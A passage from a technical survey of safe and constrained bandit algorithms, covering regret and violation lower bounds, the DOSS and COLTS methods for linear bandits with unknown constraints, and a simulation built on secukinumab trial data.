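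Mixtures do help with learning, because the best plan keeps playing both B and C and so gives the learner data on them without adding regret. With only one kind of user, a minimum for each arm forces the learner to play every arm regularly, and earlier work used this to achieve regret that stops growing. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that regret keeps growing in their example, which has several kinds of users. The best plan there never shows some arms to some users, so the learner has to test those combinations deliberately, and its regret grows at least like log T.

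These results assume that an arm's risk never changes. If the constraints can change arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than T (Mannor et al., 2009). *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana et al., 2026) therefore gives bounds that depend on the total drift, which is the distance of the mean risks from fixed values, summed over all rounds. If the learner sees after each round what result every arm would have given, the bounds on regret and violation are both of order √T + drift. If it sees only the result of the arm it played, the violation bound keeps this order but the regret bound rises to √T + drift·√T.

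The difference is large even for a brief change. If B's risk rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for 1,000 of the 50,000 rounds, the drift is 200 and √T is about 224. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the regret expression is about 420 when the learner sees all the arms and about 45,000 when it sees only the arm it plays, which is almost useless for a run of 50,000 rounds. The second algorithm also starts by playing all arms, including the unsafe ones, equally often for about √T rounds.

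In *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026) ask whether a second trial of the same treatments would lead to the same decisions. Their learner rounds its estimates to a coarse grid, so small differences in the data usually disappear, and it updates its mixture only occasionally. Two runs that share the same random numbers then make identical choices with high probability. Regret and violation still grow like √T. However, a bad mixture can stay in use for a long time, and the learner can avoid violations entirely only by mixing in a strategy already known to be safely below the limit.

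Both Stradi and colleagues and Bollini and colleagues measure violation by the expected harm of the mixture. Stradi and colleagues explain that counting the harm of each arm drawn would make violation grow in proportion to T even under the best mixture. An algorithm can therefore give B to three quarters of all patients and still meet a guarantee that violation grows only like √T.

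## How many unsafe plays are unavoidable, and what forbidding them costs

The doubly optimistic strategy gives treatment B to about 537 patients over 50,000 rounds, according to the leading term of its bound. Chen and colleagues prove that no strategy can give it to fewer in the long run unless it does badly on some other problem. Hard enforcement avoids these plays altogether, and two other lower bounds quantify the reward it loses by doing so.

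### How many plays it takes to rule out B

The proof adapts the two-world argument for ordinary bandits. In the real world, B has a mean reward of 0.7 and a risk of 0.6. The second world is identical except that B's risk is 0.5, which makes B the best safe arm.

B's rewards are the same in both worlds, so all the information comes from the harm readings, at d(0.6‖0.5) = 0.0201 per play. Let p be the average share of rounds in which the learner plays B in the real world, and q the share in the second world. Then

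(average plays of B in the real world) × 0.0201 ≥ d(p‖q).

A good learner has a small p and a large q. If p is at most 1% and q at least 99%, the right-hand side is at least 4.5, so the learner must give B to at least 223 patients on average.

The logarithm comes from the same condition as for ordinary bandits, that plays of every arm except the best safe one must grow more slowly than any positive power of T. Under this condition, the divergence d(p‖q) grows like log T. Dividing log T by 0.0201 gives 49.7 log T, or 537 plays at T = 50,000, which equals the leading term of the upper bound.

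For any other arm, the second world raises the mean reward to just above μ* if it is lower, and reduces the risk to α if it is higher. If an arm's rewards and harm readings are independent, the information from the two adds up. Proposition 6 of Chen and colleagues therefore says that when T is large, each arm other than the best safe one needs at least about

log T / (d(μ‖μ*) + d(ν‖α))

plays. As in the upper bound, a divergence counts only if the arm falls short on that measure.

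The inequality for B also applies to a learner that never plays B in the first world. The left-hand side is then zero, so p and q must be equal, and the learner never plays B in the second world either, where it loses at least 0.2 per round. Without prior knowledge about B, a learner that guarantees no unsafe plays therefore has linear regret on some problem.

Arms just above the limit are much harder to rule out. If B's risk were 0.51, each play would provide only 0.0002 nats of information. Any algorithm that plays B in 99% of 50,000 rounds when B is safe would have to play it in more than a quarter of them when its risk is 0.51.

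### Arms that are bad on both counts

The upper bound divides log T by the larger of the two divergences, and the lower bound divides it by their sum. For B and C only one divergence counts, so the bounds agree. They differ for an arm like D, which has a mean reward of 0.3 and a risk of 0.6. At T = 50,000, the leading term for D is 131 plays in the upper bound and 106 in the lower.

The upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of two, because the sum of the two divergences is never more than twice the larger one. They differ by exactly that factor when the divergences are equal. For example, if D's mean reward were 0.4, both divergences would be 0.0201. The upper bound would then be 49.7 log T, or 537 plays, and the lower bound 24.8 log T, or 269 plays.

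The gap arises because the learner treats rewards and harm readings separately, as Chen and colleagues explain, and needs conclusive evidence from one of them alone. After 300 plays of this improved D, the evidence from each is about 6.0, compared with a log T of 10.8, so neither is enough by itself, although the two combined would be.

The factor of two applies only if reward and harm are independent. If they are dependent, the two-world argument gives different results. The table shows three versions of D, each with mean reward 0.4 and risk 0.6, for a learner that has to do well however reward and harm are related.

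| Benefit and side effect in D | Information per play | Plays needed at T = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient has exactly one of the two | 0.02 | about 540 |
| Independent | 0.04 | about 270 |
| Only patients with the side effect benefit | 0.14 | about 80 |

In the first version, the harm reading adds no information beyond the reward, so the doubly optimistic strategy is as good as possible. In the third, 40% of patients have both the benefit and the side effect, 20% have only the side effect, 40% have neither, and none have only the benefit. If D were safe and as good as A, at least as many patients would have only the benefit as have only the side effect, so few plays are needed to see that D is not both. The bound for the doubly optimistic strategy allows about seven times as many plays as necessary.

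Simply adding the two kinds of evidence would count the same evidence twice in the first version, and the strategy could then drop a safe treatment with the same pattern too early. A better strategy would also have to learn how the outcomes are related. It would not help with B, whose reward is already high enough, so ruling out B takes 49.7 log T plays however the outcomes are related.

### What a small safety margin costs

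The lower bounds for hard enforcement concern lotteries, because a learner cannot safely try an unrelated arm. To prove that regret must grow as the known safe arm's margin shrinks, Pacchiano and colleagues also compare two worlds. With a limit of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, the arms could be as follows:

| Arm | Mean reward | Risk in world 1 | Risk in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe arm | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
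| Strong arm | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weak arm | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Uncertain arm | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

In world 1, the best lottery plays the known safe arm with probability 2/3 and the strong arm with probability 1/3, and earns 0.53 per round. In world 2, the uncertain arm should replace the known safe arm, which raises earnings to 0.73. The proof mistakenly treats playing only the uncertain arm as best in world 2, but the bound still holds after correction.

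The learner has to play the uncertain arm to find out which world it is in. In world 1, the margin allows only a third of all plays to go to the two risky arms, so each play of the uncertain arm replaces a play of the strong arm and loses 0.4 in expected reward.

In world 1, a learner with low regret has at least a 50% chance of giving the known safe arm at least half of its total probability. In world 2, that chance is at most about 9%. Behaving this differently in the two worlds requires at least 0.5 nats of information. The harm readings have a standard deviation of 1, and their means differ by 0.15 between the worlds, so each play of the uncertain arm provides 0.15²/2 ≈ 0.011 nats. The learner therefore needs at least 44 plays of that arm in world 1, which reduce its total reward by about 18.

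The general bound is slightly looser. If the run is long enough, regret on some problem is at least

(1 − r₀) / (21·margin²),

where r₀ is the mean reward of the known safe arm. This gives 13 in the example. Halving the margin brings the two worlds closer together and raises the bound to 53. The factor 1 − r₀ keeps all mean rewards at or below 1. The first version of the proof, which Pacchiano and colleagues published in 2020, lacked this factor and used an arm with a mean reward of 4.

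These amounts are small for a run of 50,000 rounds. For a fixed margin, the bound does not grow with T, so the average loss per round can still approach zero. The bound becomes proportional to T only if the margin shrinks like 1/√T, and even then it is at most about (1 − r₀)/457 per round. Pacchiano and colleagues left open whether the square of the margin is the right dependence. Their proof uses only the average risk over the run, so it also applies to a learner that may exceed the limit in some rounds but must stay within it on average.

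### A cost that grows with the run

A lower bound by Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, does grow with T. They also study lotteries and a known safe strategy, but measure losses instead of rewards and let an adversary choose those losses. The harm readings still come from fixed distributions. Under hard enforcement, every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order

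(difference / margin)·√T + √(ω·T).

Here "difference" is the typical loss per round from using the known safe strategy instead of the best permitted one, and ω is the best strategy's average loss. The first term comes from the safety limit, and the second would be there without it. The proof uses losses drawn at random from fixed distributions, so the extra loss does not depend on an adversary who reacts to the learner.

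The first term comes from the reward lost by mixing in the known safe strategy while the best lottery's risk is uncertain. If that lottery lies exactly on the limit and the learner knows its risk only to within 0.01, the safe strategy's share must be about 3% when its risk is 0.3 below the limit and 25% when its risk is 0.03 below. The uncertainty shrinks like 1/√t, so these losses add up to order √T.

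With C as the known safe arm, the margin is 0.3 and the best lottery earns 0.3 more per round than C, so the ratio is 1. At T = 50,000, the first term is about 224, ignoring constants. If C's risk were 0.47, the best choice would be A alone, which earns 0.2 more than C. The ratio would then be 0.2/0.03, and the first term about 1,490. But a hospital whose current treatment is nearly as good as the best permitted one would lose little, even with a small margin.

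Genalti and colleagues also give an algorithm, SOLB. The first term of its regret bound depends on the difference, the margin and √T in the same way. The second term has an extra factor of 1/margin, which they conjecture is unnecessary. The proof produces another term, proportional to 1/margin⁶, which the final bound leaves out because it hardly grows with T. For three arms and a margin of 0.3, this term exceeds three billion at usual confidence levels. The guarantee is therefore informative only for runs of billions of rounds, although the algorithm may do much better in practice.

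The same paper also presents COLB, a version for soft enforcement. COLB needs no known safe strategy, and its regret bound is of order √(K·ω·T), ignoring logarithmic factors, and does not depend on a margin. But its total expected harm above the limit can reach order √(K·T), while SOLB stays within the limit in every round with high probability.

### What each side can claim

The unsafe plays of B are unavoidable only for a learner that must find the best safe arm whatever the risks turn out to be. For such a learner, supporters of soft enforcement can say that these plays come from the problem and not from a poor algorithm. Their learner needs only the limit and the readings from its own plays. A hospital that knows C is safe and is content with it can avoid unsafe plays entirely, but it gets 0.2 less reward per patient than it would with A.

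Hard enforcement can protect every patient from unsafe arms, but only if the learner starts with an arm known to be safe and can explore from there through related arms. Lotteries also work when the arms are unrelated, but they can still assign a patient to the unsafe arm B. Both approaches reduce the learner's reward, especially when the starting arm is close to the safety limit.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of unsafe plays under soft enforcement. If earlier trials had shown that B's risk was either 0.6 or 0.4, each new patient would provide d(0.6‖0.4) = 0.081 nats of information, and the lower bound would fall from 537 plays to about 133. If they had shown that B's risk was above 0.5, the learner would not need to play B.

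## Whether logarithmic regret survives when actions vary continuously

The logarithmic bounds so far apply to a small set of unrelated arms. When the learner can choose any dose in a range, strictly enforcing the safety limit leads to regret of order √T. A learner willing to break the limit slightly can keep lost reward logarithmic, but no learner can guarantee logarithmic totals for both lost reward and violations.

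### Lost reward and violation as separate totals

*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* studies a soft version of the earlier linear model, in which an action x has mean reward θ·x and mean risk φ·x, with θ and φ unknown. The actions come from a known polytope, a region with flat sides, and the model can include several kinds of risk, each with its own limit. The learner starts without a known safe action.

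The paper keeps two totals:

lost reward = Σ max(0, θ·x* − θ·x),

violation = Σ max(0, φ·x − α).

The first total adds up, over all plays, how far each action's reward falls short of that of the best safe action, x*. The second adds up how far each action exceeds the safety limit, using the largest excess when there are several limits. Negative gaps count as zero, so an unsafe action with a high reward doesn't reduce the first total, and a very cautious action doesn't reduce the second. Safe-bandit regret adds up the larger of the two gaps on each play, so it lies between the larger total and the sum of both.

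There was good reason to expect logarithmic regret. A learner that knows the safety limits also knows the region of safe actions, and a linear reward is highest at one of that region's finitely many corners. Suppose every other corner is worse than the best by at least Δ. In each round, let ρ be the largest difference between a plausible value of the chosen action's reward and its true value. An optimistic learner picks a wrong corner only when ρ is at least Δ, and it then loses at most ρ, which is at most ρ²/Δ. Each play reduces the uncertainty in the direction played, so the squares ρ² add up to only about d²·log² T over T rounds in d dimensions. Regret is therefore at most of order d²·log² T/Δ.

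This argument needs a fixed list of corners. When the limits depend on an unknown φ, the learner doesn't know where the corners are.

### One drug with an unknown slope

The simplest case already shows the difficulty. A dose x between 0 and 1 has a benefit of x and a mean harm of a·x, and the limit on harm is 1/4. The learner must therefore

maximise x subject to a·x ≤ 1/4.

The drug is either slightly harsher than average, with a = (1+κ)/2, or slightly milder, with a = (1−κ)/2, for some small κ. The best safe dose is 1/(4a), which is 1/(2(1+κ)) for the harsher drug and 1/(2(1−κ)) for the milder one. The two doses differ by κ/(1−κ²), or roughly κ. With κ = 0.01, they are 0.495 and 0.505.

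The midpoint between the two drugs' best doses is 1/(2(1−κ²)). Any dose below it loses at least κ/2 of benefit if the drug is the milder one, and any dose at or above it exceeds the limit by at least κ/4 if the drug is the harsher one. Every dose is therefore a mistake for one of the two drugs, so the learner has to find out which drug it has.

If the harm readings have a standard deviation of 1, each patient provides at most κ²/2 nats of information, so the learner needs on the order of 1/κ² patients to tell the two drugs apart, or 10,000 when κ is 0.01. If κ = 1/√T, the whole run yields at most half a nat. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how differently a learner can behave on so little evidence. It implies that, for at least one of the drugs, the learner has at least a 15% chance of dosing on the wrong side in half of all rounds. When that happens, the lost reward or violation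 is at least κT/8 = √T/8, so its expected value for that drug is at least about √T/53.

At T = 50,000 this bound is only about 4, but its growth rate matters more. A run a hundred times as long raises the bound tenfold and only doubles log² T.

The √T bound for ordinary bandits uses arms whose means nearly tie, but there are no near-ties among the corners here. For κ up to 1/4, a dose of 0 loses at least 0.4 of benefit and a dose of 1 exceeds the limit by at least 1/8, regardless of how long the run is. If the learner knew *a*, its totals could stay of order log² T.

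The difficult pair of drugs changes with T, so the proof rules out a logarithmic guarantee that depends only on how well separated the corners are. It doesn't exhibit one drug that is hard for every learner at every T. But the cause is quite general. Errors of about 1/√t in each round add up to order √T, as they do with the proportions of a mixture. A related difficulty appears when the learner only has to name the best safe policy at the end. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu) shows that identifying this policy exactly is statistically unstable.

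With separate arms the problem doesn't arise, because there is no slightly stronger version of treatment A that the learner could choose by mistake.

### DOSS errs on the side of reward

The lower bound applies to the larger of total lost reward and total violation, so the learner can choose which one to keep small. Hard enforcement keeps violation at zero but allows lost reward of order √T. Doubly-optimistic safe selection (DOSS) keeps lost reward small but allows violation of order √T. In each round, the learner permits every action that would satisfy all limits for at least one plausible φ, then plays the permitted action with the highest plausible reward.

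Suppose the drug's true slope is 0.5 and the harm limit is 0.25, so the best safe dose is 0.5. If the plausible slopes run from 0.45 to 0.55, DOSS assumes 0.45 and gives a dose of 0.25/0.45 = 0.556, which causes harm 0.028 above the limit. When the range narrows to 0.49–0.51, the dose falls to 0.510 and the excess harm to 0.005. DOSS loses no benefit because its dose approaches 0.5 from above, whereas a pessimistic learner's dose would approach it from below. The excesses add up to order √T.

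In general, DOSS loses reward of order d²·log² T/G, where G is a problem-dependent gap. Its constraint violation is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Together, these rates match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee on violation still allows unsafe plays in almost every round. As long as the true φ stays within the plausible range, every action that DOSS chooses touches or exceeds at least d of the true constraints. If one of them is an unknown limit, hitting it exactly would be a coincidence, so DOSS breaks the limit in almost every round. In the drug example, nearly all 50,000 patients would get too much, mostly by a tiny amount. With separate arms, double optimism leads to only a logarithmic number of unsafe plays, though some are well above the limit.

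### Learning which constraints bind

The proof of the log² T bound replaces the unknown corners with sets of constraints, which the learner can identify. In d dimensions, a corner is a point where d constraints hold with equality. The positions of the corners are uncertain, but there are only finitely many sets of d constraints.

The paper's example has two variables:

maximise x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1/2, x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.

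The learner knows the last three constraints but not the first. The best safe action is (1, 1/2), with a reward of 2. Five of the six pairs of constraints meet at a point:

| Constraints met exactly | Point | Reward | What is wrong with it | Uncertainty ρ needed to play it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1/2 and x₁ = 1 | (1, 1/2) | 2 | Nothing | Any |
| x₂ = 1/2 and x₁ = x₂ | (1/2, 1/2) | 1.5 | Low reward | 1/8 |
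| x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | Exceeds the limit by 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | Low reward | 1 |
| x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | Low reward | 2 |

The sixth pair, x₂ = 1/2 and x₂ = 0, consists of parallel lines.

The value of 1/8 in the second row comes from two competing facts. With uncertainty ρ, the learner may believe that the limit on x₂ is as high as 1/2 + ρ. That moves the corner to (1/2 + ρ, 1/2 + ρ), where the true reward is 1.5 + 3ρ. But DOSS only plays actions whose optimistic reward is at least 2, and optimism overstates the reward by at most ρ, so the true reward of whatever it plays is at least 2 − ρ. Both can hold only if

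1.5 + 3ρ ≥ 2 − ρ, which means ρ ≥ 1/8.

The gap G is the smallest such value over the wrong pairs, so here G = 1/8. A pair can be wrong because its reward is low or it breaks a limit, and whichever failing requires more uncertainty determines when DOSS drops it. The confidence-bound strategy for separate arms has the same feature.

DOSS plays a wrong pair only when ρ is at least G. Since the squares of ρ add up to order d²·log² T, this happens in at most order d²·log² T/G² rounds. DOSS loses at most ρ ≤ ρ²/G in each of these rounds, so the total lost reward is at most order d²·log² T/G. In all other rounds DOSS plays the right pair, setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to the highest plausible limit. That limit is at least 1/2, so the reward is at least 2 and DOSS loses nothing. DOSS soon identifies x₁ ≤ 1 and the unknown limit on x₂ as the constraints that matter, though it never learns the exact value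 of the unknown limit.

Most of the paper's technical work goes into extending the last step to any number of constraints. The extension requires any d of the constraints that meet at x* to be independent, which fails if, say, two of them are identical. Without this condition, both totals are still of order d√T, a weaker bound that holds for any convex region. The paper also proves that the factor 1/G can't be avoided, because any method with reasonable totals on every problem must have at least one total that reaches order log T/G on some problem with a gap of at least G.

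### Three ways back to a logarithm

Violation grows like √T only because the learner must locate x* with unlimited precision. The paper gives three cases where this precision isn't needed, and in each, total regret and total violation are both of order log² T.

One is a tolerance ε, under which only violations larger than ε count. Their total is at most of order d²·log² T/ε, because DOSS can exceed a limit by more than ε only while ρ is above ε. The bound holds for every ε at once, and the learner doesn't need to know which value its users have in mind. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, defends such tolerances on practical grounds. A drop in a liver-function score slightly beyond the permitted amount has practically the same effect on a patient as a drop just within it, and engineers build wide safety factors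 into their components.

The defence works only if small violations of the stated limit are acceptable. If they are not, a learner could run DOSS with the limit lowered by ε, provided some action satisfies the lower limit. Violations of the original limit would then total order log² T/ε, but the learner would give up some reward in every round. In the drug example, lowering the harm limit from 0.25 to 0.24 cuts the target dose from 0.50 to 0.48, which loses 1,000 units of benefit over 50,000 patients.

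In the second case, the unknown risk parameters lie on a known grid. The paper mentions drug discovery, where a compound either binds to a receptor or doesn't. If the slope a must be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the best safe dose is 0.625, 0.5 or 0.417, respectively. Once the readings have excluded the two wrong slopes, DOSS gives exactly the right dose. The bound has the same form as before, except that the smallest mistake a wrong grid value can cause replaces G if it is smaller.

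The third case is a finite list of actions. Suppose the earlier drug, whose best safe dose is 0.8 under a limit of 0.5, comes in tablets of 0.1 and its benefit equals the dose. The mistake with the smallest gap is a dose of 0.9, which exceeds the limit by 0.0625. Both totals are then at most of order d²·log² T divided by this gap. Tablets of 0.01 would make the gap ten times smaller and the bound ten times larger. For a given T, sufficiently fine steps remove the advantage over a continuous dose.

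### Limits that change from round to round

DOSS pools readings from different rounds, which requires the limits to stay the same. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) shows how important this requirement is. In its model, both the losses and the constraints may change every round, and the learner sees only a noisy value of each constraint. The learner must do as well as the best fixed action that satisfies all the constraints.

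In two hypothetical worlds, a dose of x again has a benefit of x. In the first, every patient tolerates doses up to 0.5, but each measurement of the dose's distance from the limit is too high or too low by 0.3, with equal probability. In the second, the measurements are exact, but half of the patients tolerate only 0.2 and the other half tolerate 0.8. The measurements have the same distribution in both worlds, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A dose of 0.4 loses 0.1 of benefit per patient in the first world and exceeds the patient's own limit by 0.1 on average in the second. Any other dose does worse in one of the two worlds. Over 50,000 patients, either the lost benefit in the first world or the violation in the second must therefore total at least 5,000.

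This construction treats the same randomness as measurement error in one world and as real variation in the other. If the learner knows that the measurement error is Gaussian and how large it is, it can distinguish the two worlds, but only very slowly. Aggarwal proves that one of the totals must still grow at least like T·(log log T/log T)², which is faster than any power of T below 1, such as T^0.99.

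Allowing later savings to offset earlier excesses helps a great deal. The algorithm in that paper, LEDGER, keeps a running balance of the observed excess, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, and weights the constraint more heavily as the balance grows. Its regret is of order √T, and the largest excess over any stretch of consecutive rounds is of order √(T·log T).

The extra logarithm is necessary even with a single fixed constraint. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, Aggarwal gives a pair of problems in which regret or the final net excess must reach √(T·log T)/4, about 184 at T = 50,000. Violation without offsetting is at least as large as the net excess, so this bound also applies to the totals used for DOSS. At least one of DOSS's two √T bounds must therefore keep a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The two constraints in this pair get closer together as T grows, unlike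 the corners in the one-drug example.

### DOSS against a cautious method

*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* simulates the two-variable example with 10,000 rounds, 30 runs and Gaussian noise of variance 0.1. It compares DOSS with Safe-LTS, the pessimistic Thompson sampling method described earlier, which started from the safe action (0, 0) with a margin of 1/2.

| | DOSS | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
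| Average lost reward | Close to 0 | Over 7,000 |
| Average violation | About 800 | 0 |

In a few runs, DOSS's lost reward reached about 100. In most runs, it played a wrong pair of constraints fewer than 100 times, far below the theorem's bound. Violations larger than 0.05 had almost stopped by round 5,000. Safe-LTS was still choosing actions well inside the safe region at the end, and its average risk over the run was about 0.3 below the limit.

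The paper describes DOSS's total violation as nearly four times smaller than Safe-LTS's total lost reward, but by these figures the ratio is closer to nine. Neither ratio shows which method is better, because violation measures harm and reward measures benefit. Per round, DOSS exceeded a limit of 0.5 by 0.08 on average, or 16%, and Safe-LTS lost about 0.7 of a possible reward of 2. Safe-LTS is also a fairly weak baseline, since its bound and simulation results are both worse than LC-LUCB's.

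### From an intractable choice to a linear program

The simulation has only two variables and one unknown limit because finding the action that DOSS should play is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Each plausible φ gives its own polytope of permitted actions, and the learner has to search the union of all of them. The simulation used a simpler set of plausible values, which reduces the search to (2d)^(m+1) ordinary optimisation problems per round, where d is the number of variables and m is the number of unknown limits. That is 16 problems in the simulation, but it would be about 3.6 trillion with nine variables and nine unknown limits.

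COLTS, the method of Gangrade and Saligrama, replaces this search with random draws. In each round, the learner adds noise to its estimates of θ and φ and solves the resulting problem as if the noisy values were true. When the set of actions is a polytope, that problem is a single linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The noise needs some care. The method makes progress when the draw is favourable to x*, so that x* appears to satisfy every limit and to be at least as rewarding as it really is. With independent noise, the reward and each of the m limits would all need a favourable draw of their own. If each had a probability of 0.28, nine limits and one reward would succeed together about three times in a million. COLTS instead draws one random vector ζ and uses it everywhere:

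noisy θ = estimate of θ + β·V^(−1/2)·ζ,

noisy φ = estimate of φ − β·V^(−1/2)·ζ, for every limit.

V and β determine the uncertainty w(x) in the linear model. Because the signs are opposite, a draw that makes x* look more rewarding also makes it look safer on every limit. If ζ is drawn from a sphere of radius √(3d), the draw is favourable with probability at least about 0.28, however many limits there are.

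A noisy problem can still have no solution, or one that is unsafe. Gangrade and Saligrama deal with this in three ways:

- S-COLTS needs a known safe action with a positive margin. It scales each solution back towards that action until even its worst plausible risk is within the limits.
- E-COLTS needs some action to have a positive margin, but the learner doesn't have to know which. It spends a number of rounds of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, on a fixed set of exploratory actions, which eventually ensures that the noisy problem has a solution.
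- R-COLTS only needs a safe action to exist. In each round it draws several vectors ζ, solves the problem for each, and plays the solution with the highest apparent reward.

The number of draws in R-COLTS grows like log t. It is about 100 at round 50,000, and from then on the chance that none of the draws is favourable is negligible.

The table leaves out logarithmic factors except in the first row. "Shortfall" is how much less an action earns than x*.

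| Method | Lost reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| DOSS | d²·log² T/G on a polytope, d√T in general | d√T |
| S-COLTS | (1 + shortfall/margin)·d^(3/2)·√T | 0 |
| E-COLTS | The same for the best available action, plus a term of order 1/margin⁴ | d^(3/2)·√T |
| R-COLTS | d^(3/2)·√T | d^(3/2)·√T |

The margin in the second and third rows can be hard to obtain, because even giving no drugs may not provide it. Suppose one compound needs a proportional dose of a second to control its side effects, so that the limit has the form φ₁x₁ − φ₂x₂ ≤ 0. Zero doses satisfy this limit with no margin, so S-COLTS can't start from there. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) studies how a learner can find an action with nearly the largest possible margin, or detect that no action satisfies the limits. This search begins before the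 learner knows any safe action, so it can break the limits. DOSS and R-COLTS don't need a margin.

Gangrade and Saligrama tested their methods on a problem with nine variables and nine unknown limits, using 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. S-COLTS and Safe-LTS never broke a limit. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret. It also ran about five times faster, because Safe-LTS has to solve a problem with curved constraints in each round. With one draw per round and no forced exploration, the soft version had a median lost reward of about 600 and a violation of roughly 3,300. More draws per round reduced lost reward and raised violation slightly. All runs used a sphere of radius 0.5, about a tenth of the radius in the proofs, so the lost-reward bounds don't cover them.

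Both general bounds for R-COLTS are worse than those for DOSS by a factor of √d. The same extra factor appears in the bounds for every known efficient method for linear bandits, and for the relaxed version of DOSS. A bigger drawback is that no COLTS variant has a proved log² T bound on lost reward. Gangrade and Saligrama take the figure of 600 as a hint that a stronger bound may hold, since it is far below the roughly 6,600 that d·√(T·log T) would give, but they leave the proof open. For now, the only method proved to have logarithmic lost reward in this setting becomes impractical with more than a handful of unknown limits.

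## What to limit: mean risk, number of unsafe plays or size of the excess

DOSS makes many tiny violations, so its count of unsafe plays is high but its total excess is fairly low. The same difference appears with separate arms when an arm's risk is just above the limit, and figures from a real drug trial show how large it can get.

### Five doses of an arthritis drug

Chen and colleagues ran their strategies on data from a trial of secukinumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In that trial, Genovese, Durez and colleagues (2013, *Efficacy and safety of secukinumab in patients with rheumatoid arthritis*) randomly assigned 237 patients to a placebo or one of four monthly doses. The reward is the share of patients whose arthritis improved by a standard criterion, and the risk is the share who got an infection. With a risk limit of 0.21, the best safe arm is the 75 mg dose. The last two columns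 give each dose's coefficient of log T in the bounds of Theorem 1.

| Dose | Reward μ | Risk ν | Reward gap Δ | Safety gap Γ | Regret term | Unsafe plays term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.109 | 0 | 4.5 | – |
| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 3.8 | 29 |
| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.184 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.209 | 0.004 | 0 | 124.5 | – |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.293 | 0 | 0.083 | 4.3 | 52 |

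The patients are simulated. For each play, the computer independently draws whether the patient responds and whether they get an infection, using the probabilities in the table. Over 500 runs of 50,000 rounds, the fully Bayesian strategy, which uses a low quantile as its safety index, had the lowest average regret and the fewest unsafe plays. Both strategies with random reward scores beat the one based only on confidence bounds, although their regret varied more between runs. Chen and colleagues caution that yes/no outcomes suit the Bayesian methods' priors unusually well.

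The test compares algorithms and can't show which dose is best. With about 47 patients per dose, each infection rate has a standard error of roughly 0.06, which is too large to tell whether 75 mg or 150 mg is riskier. The first two rewards also seem to be swapped, because Genovese and colleagues report a 34% response on placebo and at least 36% on every dose of the drug. Swapping them back leaves the regret total unchanged and raises the total for unsafe plays from about 81 to about 93.

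Real trials are also far smaller. Suppose all 237 patients had taken 300 mg and 29.3% had got infections. Then N·d(0.293‖0.21) would be 4.5, which is less than log 237 (5.5), so a doubly optimistic learner could not have ruled out the riskiest dose, even with the narrower confidence bounds used in the simulation.

### Where the asymptotic formula stops being useful

The leading terms add up to about 137·log T for regret and 81·log T for unsafe plays, or roughly 1,480 and 880 at 50,000 rounds. The unsafe plays comprise about 570 of the 300 mg dose and 320 of the 25 mg dose. The learner drops the 25 mg dose mainly because it works poorly, since ruling it out on the infection readings alone would take about 1,600 plays.

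The regret figure is much less useful, because about 124 of the 137 come from the 150 mg dose. This dose is safe and only 0.004 worse than the best, so playing it in all 50,000 rounds would add 200 to the regret, but its term in the formula is about 1,350. The formula assumes that the learner plays the dose until it can distinguish 150 mg from 75 mg, which would take about 337,000 plays. That many plays fit only in runs longer than about 400,000 rounds.

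Chen and colleagues report that simulated regret stayed well within the theoretical bound, but the bound is so loose that this is weak support for the theory. The other three doses contribute about 136 and 150 mg can add at most 200, so a more realistic ceiling is around 340.

### Lowering the limit to 0.19

Chen and colleagues chose a limit of 0.21 to keep the safety gaps large enough for runs of this length. They also tried 0.19, which makes 150 mg unsafe and leaves 75 mg as the best safe dose. The next table compares the 150 mg dose under four limits, using the leading term and capping plays at 50,000.

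| Limit | Excess of 150 mg | Regret per play | Unsafe plays of 150 mg, at most | Total excess, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.210 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.208 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 0.200 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 43,200 | 390 |
| 0.190 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 9,450 | 180 |

From the first row to the second, the limit changes by 0.002 and the possible number of unsafe plays rises from zero to 50,000. Regret per play doesn't change, because the lost reward of 0.004 is still the larger gap.

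Halving a small excess quadruples the number of plays needed to rule out the arm but doubles the total excess. Once that number reaches the length of the run, reducing the excess further reduces the total.

At a limit of 0.19, Theorem 1 gives about 28·log T for regret and 936·log T for unsafe plays, summed over all doses. Chen and colleagues state coefficients of roughly 40 and 1,500, closer to the 38 and 1,389 from the Bayesian bound with its factor of 2/3. With either bound, the regret coefficient falls sharply from 137, yet average regret in the simulation rose slightly. The learner now drops the 150 mg dose sooner, but each play of it adds 0.019 to the regret instead of 0.004.

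Going by the leading terms, the stricter limit raises the number of unsafe plays from about 880 to 10,100 and the total excess from about 60 to 240. But patients are better off under the stricter limit, because fewer of them get 150 mg or 300 mg. So neither measure is suitable for comparing trials with different limits.

### Only the larger gap matters

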